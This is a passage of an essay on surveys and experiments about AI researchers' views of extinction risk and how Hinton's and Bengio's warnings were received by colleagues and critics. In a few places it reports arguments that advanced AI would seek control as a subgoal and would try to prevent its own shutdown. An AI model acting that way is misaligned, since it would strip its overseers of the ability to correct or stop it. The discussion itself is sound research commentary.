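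*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that shows how much self-selection can affect estimates of the risk. Before a Harvard event on AI and extinction began, attendees answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' main question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. The attendees were not ML researchers, the wording differed slightly, and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap must come from who chose to attend.

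### How much depends on the wording

The clearest evidence of a framing effect is in the 2023 survey. Researchers gave a mean of 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome, but when AI Impacts asked half of them directly about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was about 16%. For the first question, they were to assume that machines would surpass people at every task, which should make disaster more likely. Perhaps dividing 100% among five outcomes reminded them of the other four. The seven-point difference is larger than the change in the mean answer to either question from one survey to the next.

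Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two versions of the question, one of which gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison. ML researchers are used to working with probabilities and may be less affected by how a question is asked, but a figure like 5% or 10% still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

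Framing affects the comparison between years less, because the questions stayed the same and any bias from their wording should be in every survey. It is a bigger problem for the claim that many researchers are privately worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that asking such questions already promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. It also pointed to the concerns of effective altruists, whose movement has increasingly focused on such threats. The survey's funding invites this suspicion, since much of it came from Open Philanthropy, which also supported the Center for AI Safety.

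AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four different questions about extinction or similar outcomes all produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. This is a good answer to the objection that one badly written question produced the result, but it doesn't address the possibility that all four asked people to put a number on something they had hardly considered.

Surveys by other groups have found lower numbers. In a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, the 524 respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" outcome. In a 2022 forecasting project, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while people with a record of accurate forecasts put it at 0.38%. The 2022 survey on whether an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible covered only researchers who work on language. It had 327 participants out of a target population of 6,323, and 36%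 of the participants thought such a catastrophe was plausible while 64% disagreed.

### Worried on a form, and otherwise not

Portfolio contrasts AI Impacts' results with a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers who described their main concern in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of disaster may still worry more from day to day about disinformation or lost jobs. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

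This weakens the argument that researchers who believed in the risk were keeping quiet out of fear. Half the field may put the risk at 10% or more, but many of these people don't bring up extinction at work because they seldom think about it, not because they are waiting for someone famous to go first. The number who were afraid to speak must be smaller than the surveys suggest, but AI Impacts' questions can't show by how much.

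*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, gives past hype as another reason for silence, as Krueger does in New Scientist. After the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed, academics learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. A researcher trained this way may avoid talking about extinction for the same reason she avoids promising household robots. The writer thinks this caution matters less today because AI systems can already do so much that "not much speculation is needed". If so, ChatGPT made extinction easier to discuss by making the subject less speculative, which had little to do with any cover from Hinton and Bengio. Some colleagues tell the writer that AI will surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

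For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their reactions to common arguments. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's warning that AI systems would adopt control as a subgoal. The experts who knew the least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned.

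Field's result suggests that explaining the argument might persuade people more than putting a famous name on it. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried read about AI safety. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger sample. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, but again the researchers couldn't tell which came first. Seniority made little difference to the estimates, so if junior researchers were quieter than professors, a difference in belief does not seem to be the reason.

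### The missing questions

Grace and colleagues report no questions about Hinton or Bengio, or about whether respondents would say in public what they had written on the form. In introducing the survey of 111 experts, Field names the two men as prominent researchers who think AI could endanger civilization. This doesn't show whether they had influenced the experts surveyed.

The closest thing to a measure of respectability is an AI Impacts survey question about how far other people's concerns about future risks from AI were "due to misunderstandings of AI research". In 2022, 59% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In October 2023, five months after Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others had signed a statement on extinction, 55% still did. Some respondents were probably thinking of the general public and would have made an exception for Hinton. Even so, someone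 who raised these concerns with other researchers in late 2023 could expect skepticism.

The conversation seems to have become easier since then. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with researchers about AI systems taking over AI research. All but two participants were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI. The two exceptions disliked the term. Nobody had interviewed the same people in 2022, so the study can't show when the change happened, and speaking openly takes less nerve in a private interview than in a lecture.

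AI Impacts lists no survey after December 2024, so its series does not cover the Hugging Face attack or Coxon's resignation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. The sample is too small and the question too different for the poll to extend the earlier figures.

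### Experiments on messages and cover

None of the surveys and interviews described so far presented the same warning to similar groups but attributed it to different people, so they cannot show whether it matters who gives the warning. The organizers of the Harvard survey questioned their audience before and after the event, but no second audience heard the same case from someone else, so they could not separate the effect of the speakers from the effect of what they said.

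Psychologists have studied a related question about climate change, whether people become more concerned when they learn how many experts agree. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to read or not read a message saying that nearly all climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. The message raised readers' estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread in answers. Their own beliefs about climate change shifted by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. The message may not have changed their worry at all, and it did not directly increase their support for public action.

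These people learned what experts thought without changing their own minds very much. If a warning from Hinton had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations on ML researchers, it would raise their mean estimate by about 2.3 percentage points, because their answers have a standard deviation of 23 points. AI Impacts could easily have missed a change of this size between its 2022 and 2023 surveys.

But the comparison is loose, mainly because Večkalov and colleagues tested the public. Most people can't check a climate model and have good reason to rely on those who can. ML researchers are experts who can examine Hinton's argument about digital copies themselves, and they may resent being told to take his word for it. But they also know who he is and how often he was right about neural networks, so his opinion could sway them more than any percentage sways the public. The climate message also described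 near-unanimous agreement, which AI safety organizations can't honestly claim when a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less.

Economists have come closer to testing whether cover makes people more willing to dissent. In *Justifying Dissent* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American liberals whether they would post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police, a position that could cost them the approval of other liberals. All the participants saw the same article with evidence for that position. Some were offered a tweet implying that they had read the article before making up their minds, and others a tweet implying that they had made up their minds before reading it. Participants were more willing to post the first version, and other people judged those who posted it less harshly.

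Both groups had seen the article, so it could not have persuaded one more than the other. The difference came from being able to show an audience a good reason for an unpopular opinion. A doctoral student who mentions Hinton when a professor looks skeptical does much the same thing. The experiment makes it plausible that Hinton's warning could change what she says without changing what she believes, though her professor is an expert and most of the participants' Twitter followers were not.

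### A test for ML researchers

An experimenter could run a similar test on ML researchers without deceiving anyone, because the 2024 *Science* paper has an unusual mix of authors. Bengio and Hinton are listed first. Kahneman and Harari, who are famous for other things, are further down, and the list ends with Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, two much less famous AI researchers. Three groups could read the same passage on losing control of AI, each with a different one of these pairs named as its authors, while a fourth group read it with no names.

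Participants would first estimate the risk anonymously, then guess their colleagues' average estimate. Next they would receive a real request to put their name and institution under a sentence about extinction on a public website. A few months later, the experimenter could check who had accepted an invitation to an AI safety workshop.

Each use of cover would produce a different result. If Hinton's and Bengio's names persuade researchers that the warning is right, people who read it under those names should give higher private estimates than people who read it under Brauner's and Mindermann's. If the names give researchers permission to speak, private estimates should be about the same in both groups, but more of Hinton and Bengio's readers should agree to appear in public. Any effect on recruitment would show up at the workshop. The Kahneman and Harari group would show whether any famous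 name is enough or whether ML researchers need to hear the warning from another ML researcher, as Russell's experience suggests.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* between two groups, each group needs roughly

*n* ≈ 16 × *σ*² / *δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of their answers. With *σ* at 23 points, a difference of 5 points requires about 340 people per group. The 2.3 points suggested by the climate research would require 1,600. AI Impacts' 2024 sample, split four ways, would have given 395 per group, enough for the larger effect but far too few for the smaller one.

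A change in willingness to speak may be easier to find. If 10% of one group and 20% of another let the experimenter publish their names, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The sample would also need many doctoral students, who have more to lose than professors and may most need cover.

The cost and difficulty of reaching researchers, which worried Vael Gates, need not rule out this experiment, since AI Impacts has shown that someone with funding can reach well over a thousand of them. The harder problem now is that nearly every ML researcher already knows what Hinton and Bengio think. Even participants who read the passage without names have been hearing about the two men's warnings since 2023, so the experiment would measure the effect of a reminder, which is probably smaller than the effect of the original news.

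An experimenter could partly get around this by waiting for the next eminent skeptic to change sides. With a few weeks' notice, the experimenter could send the same questions to a random half of the field before the announcement and to the other half just after it, while nothing else had changed.

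## Researchers who rejected the warnings, and the replies

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the skeptic whose change of mind would attract the most attention. In 2023 he said it was a "simple fact" that people terrified of human-level AI were "rarely the people who actually build AI models". He too was arguing from authority, since he was asking the public to trust whoever builds the systems. Hinton and Bengio are the most obvious counterexamples to his claim, because few people had done more to make such models possible.

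### What two famous names can show

Those who cite the two men as evidence of the danger are relying on something like this:

1. Hinton and Bengio are leading experts on neural networks.
2. Both say that advanced AI might cause human extinction.
3. When leading experts on neural networks say this, they are probably right.
4. So advanced AI probably does threaten humanity with extinction.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The third is much weaker, because the danger also depends on how companies and governments behave, which is outside Hinton's and Bengio's field. Even on technical questions, people who are good at building something may be bad at predicting its effects. A weather forecaster earns trust when it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance, but nobody can build such a record for human extinction.

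Another problem with the third premise is that similar reasoning would show that LeCun is probably right to dismiss the danger, since he is a leading expert on neural networks.

Averaging the three laureates' opinions doesn't solve this. Take Hinton's private estimate as 50% and Bengio's as 20%, and suppose that LeCun would say 0.01%. The simple average is about 23%. Another common method is to multiply the three odds and take the cube root, which gives more influence to somebody who is very confident:

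∛(1 × 0.25 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.029, or a probability of about 3%

Anyone who wants a single number from the three men can therefore get 23% or 3%, depending on the method.

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings support a more modest conclusion, that some people who understand the technology very well do not find the danger absurd. That is a good reason to read their arguments. Their opinions may also deserve slightly more weight than LeCun's because they changed their minds. But LeCun saw the same chatbots and may have found them less impressive.

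Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, wrote in May 2023 that he and Hinton were not known for getting along. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, he said they still differed over the technical details but now agreed that AI posed serious risks in both the short and the long term. Marcus's agreement with Hinton is more informative than Bengio's, because Marcus was an opponent and had less reason to be influenced by Hinton's reputation.

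### Sutton's search for an argument

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer who refused to sign the pause letter, thought that Hinton and Bengio had nothing to back up their authority. "Yoshua and Geoff have gone to the side of fear," he told Brownell. He was extremely disappointed in both of them and said they did not "provide any worthwhile arguments". The books he had read on the subject described hypothetical scenarios of runaway AI that he did not find plausible.

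Bengio had provided an argument. His numbered hypotheses and claims had been public for six months when Brownell's article came out, and in June he and Tegmark had argued at a public Munk Debate that the danger was real. Sutton may have meant that the argument was bad, but he did not tell Brownell which premise he rejected. His doubts about runaway AI also do not apply to Bengio's simplest route to catastrophe, in which a person builds a dangerous system on purpose.

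Sutton made a better point about scenarios, which was that a detailed story can sound convincing even though every added step makes it less likely. If a story has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a chance of about 3%. The usual reply is that a scenario is only an example. With 20 such independent routes to disaster, the chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Real routes would not be independent, since a good method of controlling AI systems would block many of them at once. So the two sides disagree partly about how many separate ways things could go wrong.

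Sutton complained, accurately, about a deliberate effort to move the Overton window, but doctors also coordinated to change what people thought about smoking, and they were right. He would have had a stronger case against particular tactics, such as the press release headline that claimed more than the signers had.

### Cho and the "hero scientists"

Kyunghyun Cho, whom Bengio once supervised, did foundational work on neural machine translation that helped lead to the design behind ChatGPT. In an interview with VentureBeat in June 2023, he said he had immense respect for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun but objected to "a kind of heroism in science". Machine learning had always been the work of thousands of people, he said, and it was harmful to treat a few of them as heroes. He thought there was a reason the open letters "always put Geoff and Yoshua at the top".

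Cho was mainly criticizing how other people used the two names. A reader can agree with him completely and still find Bengio's essays persuasive.

Some of Bengio's close colleagues dismissed the subject despite his fame. Lajoie and Sridhar, both core members of his institute, Mila, and Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, began a 2023 essay by calling the extinction of humanity by superintelligent AI "a well-known Hollywood plotline".

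Cho also explained why he seldom discussed his own view of the risk. He said he was "just one individual" and that his authority was "not well-calibrated". Forecasts always involve subjective choices about which events are likely and how bad they would be, so he preferred to show his students work with small but tangible benefits. His caution is much like Fermi's in Bengio's example, and a famous colleague's warning would not remove it. But if every careful researcher followed Cho's example, governments would hear only from less careful ones.

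Cho had never signed a petition, and he did not plan to write one against the extinction statement. He thought it would be "ridiculous" to publish a letter saying there was absolutely no way a rogue AI would turn everyone into paperclips. Lists of signers are lopsided evidence because skeptics had nothing sensible to sign. A politician who sees hundreds of names under a warning, and no list of people who disagree, may conclude that hardly anyone does.

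Cho believed that effective altruists were "driving the whole thing" around existential risk. VentureBeat's interviewer noted that the Center for AI Safety said it got over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and had made at least six grants to researchers at Canadian universities and institutions, according to Brownell.

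Money on this scale can influence what junior researchers choose to work on, as Cho said. It does not explain well the warnings of Hinton, who gave up a salary to speak, or of Bengio, who told Brownell that he did not identify as an effective altruist. Rejecting opinions because of their funding would also rule out most opinions about AI, since AI companies pay many researchers and profit when people are not afraid of their products.

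### Whittaker's charge of selective courage

The week Hinton left Google, some of its former employees were angry that he was getting so much credit for courage. Meredith Whittaker had begun organizing Google workers in 2017 against a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. She says the company forced her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when younger colleagues were taking real risks.

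Whittaker was thinking of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team. Google fired Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, though the company gives a different account. Rolling Stone India contrasted her treatment with Hinton's appearance on the front page of the New York Times. O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Mitchell, too, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he was at Google. Whittaker noticed that the earliest and most specific warnings often came from women, particularly Black women and other women of color. When a famous man finally spoke, she said, the response was "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

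Hinton had already answered on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, and that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker found the comparison stunning, because the people AI systems were already hurting might well consider their problems existential. She agreed that speaking out after leaving was easier, but she didn't think it was more effective, because employees who stay can collectively refuse to do the work.

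Hinton's answers only partly explain why he said nothing when a colleague lost her job. By his own account, he became acutely aware of the existential threat only at the beginning of 2023, so he could not have warned his colleagues about it in 2020. But he did not need to fear extinction to defend someone who had been punished for writing about something else. Thinking her subject less serious was a reason not to work on it himself, but it did not justify his silence.

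Whittaker argued that warnings are effective only if the people who give them are safe, and that staying silent while an employer retaliates means accepting a system of punishment. This criticism doesn't affect whether Hinton's argument about digital copies is sound, but it does affect how much he could protect others who gave warnings. A retired scientist can make a subject respectable without being able to stop a company from firing the next person who raises it.

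Whittaker also rejected the warning itself. She saw no evidence that large models "have the spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. Neither Hinton's argument nor Bengio's requires AI systems to be conscious, because a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Bengio had also argued that a capable system would try to prevent a shutdown. Whittaker could fairly have replied that the attempt could fail, and that no chatbot in 2023 was remotely able to defend its data center.

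### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Her last objection, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, was also the most common. The linguist Emily Bender listed discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers among the harms people were neglecting. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, complained that fears of extinction were distracting people from "real risks with this technology", according to Mollman (2023). Ramón Brena gave a similar reason for refusing to sign the extinction statement.

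Critics of Big Tech and the head of a technology company could agree on this because they had different present concerns in mind. On the day of the statement, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ethical AI, told Popular Science that the warning was "self-serving hype". Dan Hendrycks, whose organization had published the statement, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

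*Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risks in public debate, criticizes the editorial. The editors' wording presupposes that extinction is not an actual risk, which is the point the two sides dispute.

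Researchers can at least test whether the warnings distract people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, described three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

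Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

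The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted *P* value accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested, three or four of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
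| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, participants thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, perhaps because losing a job seemed minor compared with human extinction. This result narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, people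 thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

These results are good evidence that ordinary readers don't stop caring about bias or jobs when they hear about extinction. They are much weaker evidence about regulators and newspaper editors, whose time and pages are limited. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a senator who spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend it on data privacy. Cho was complaining about this kind of distraction when he said the talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". After reading the transcript of a Senate hearing, he was disappointed that Sam Altman hadn't proposed any way to regulate the military use of AI, which was already happening.

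In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments took place in a single sitting, so they could not show how years of such headlines might affect readers.

### Andrew Ng asks to be convinced

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, had been dismissing such fears for years. A week after the extinction statement, he wrote in his newsletter that he still struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". But in the letter, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), he also named Bengio and Hinton as signers he really respected. He felt an "ethical responsibility" to make sure he understood the risk, especially because people he respected believed in it, and he promised to talk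 to some of them and report back.

Hinton's and Bengio's names evidently influenced Ng more than the argument alone had. He compared the fears of 2023 with those that Musk, Gates and Hawking had raised about ten years earlier, but noted that the new ones had "buy-in from prominent scientists". He also relayed the view of Chris Manning, a language researcher, that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community did not share the safety camp's fears. According to AI Impacts' figures, the field was closer to evenly split over whether the risk was at least 10%.

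Within days, Ng and Hinton recorded a conversation. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they agreed that AI researchers needed to reach something like climate scientists' consensus on global warming. Hinton said that as long as researchers disagreed, others could "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". He wanted the field to settle whether chatbots understand what they say, and thought a shared answer would bring people closer to agreement on the risks. Ng soon wrote that there was evidence that language models understand the world to some extent, so his view on that question was close to Hinton's.

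Ng and Hinton continued to disagree about extinction. In late October, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with freely available models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that he expected the fear to lead to licensing rules that would crush innovation. Hinton replied on Twitter that his departure from Google was "a data point that does not fit this conspiracy theory".

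Hinton was right that commercial interest could not explain his warnings, but Ng had been talking about companies, and a company can exploit a scientist's sincere warning. Neither man's remark bears on whether AI could cause human extinction, the question Ng had set out to investigate in June.

Ng published another letter in The Batch that Halloween, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, arguing that sensationalist claims were scaring young people away from the field. A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he asked why people who knew a lot about AI took "extreme positions", and looked to their incentives for an explanation. Sixteen months earlier, he had been asking how AI might kill everyone. He had listened to Hinton and Bengio's side because he respected them, but he did not change his mind.

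Andrew Ng was even firmer by 2026. In March he published a long thread against what he called the anti-AI coalition and claimed that its extinction message had failed with the public after the AI community pushed back, according to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026). In an August interview, he again accused a "handful" of large laboratories of spreading fear to shape regulation, according to a machine-generated summary in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). There is no public sign that LeCun, Sutton, Cho or Whittaker has changed sides either.

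### The risk of crying wolf

Some people who shared the two men's fears worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. One of them, writing in 2023, thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. In that case, by 2028 people would have had years of useful products and some moderate harms, but no catastrophe. "That whole 2023 furore" would look a bit silly, and politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. Nobody would want to hear about the danger again, even though it might be about to begin.

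The writer did not conclude that Hinton and the others should have kept quiet, but advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive and that it may take much longer than a decade. The writer also urged them to cooperate with people who work on present harms, who might well look right in five years, and not to assume that they had won, because most AI researchers probably still disagreed with them.

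Other supporters doubted that people would feel misled. They argued that if AI kept improving, the public would worry more about it every year, even without a disaster. The writer accepted this as a strong counterargument. But another participant thought that people who enjoyed using AI systems and saw no large-scale harm would decide that the "doomers" had nearly spoiled something wonderful.

How much a decade without catastrophe should lower confidence in a forecaster depends on the probability she gave. A listener might start out thinking that a scientist who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and a skeptic who gives none are equally likely to be right. Ten uneventful years are only slightly more probable on the skeptic's view, so they should lower the listener's confidence in the scientist from 50% to about 47%. If the scientist had said 90%, it should fall to about 9%.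 A warning like Hinton's can therefore remain credible after many uneventful years, as long as people remember that he did not predict the end of the world but gave a 10% chance, a number that newspaper headlines often omit.

Public interest faded. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalled the "godfathers" of AI traveling the world to warn of extinction, then said "we moved on" and began using AI to plan children's birthday parties. This could have been the backlash the writer had feared, or people may just have grown bored.

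In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that communication centered on existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization", which may reflect boredom. They suggested other reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. A message's failure to move the public doesn't show that it is false.

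The silence ended within six months, when Coxon resigned. Being ignored for a while had not discredited the old warning, and those who repeated it could by then also point to an actual incident, the attack on Hugging Face.

In September 2026, Hinton told Congress that it had about a year to act, which put his credibility at greater risk than his 2023 warnings had. An uneventful 2028 would not prove him wrong, because he did not predict a catastrophe by then, but many people will remember only the deadline.
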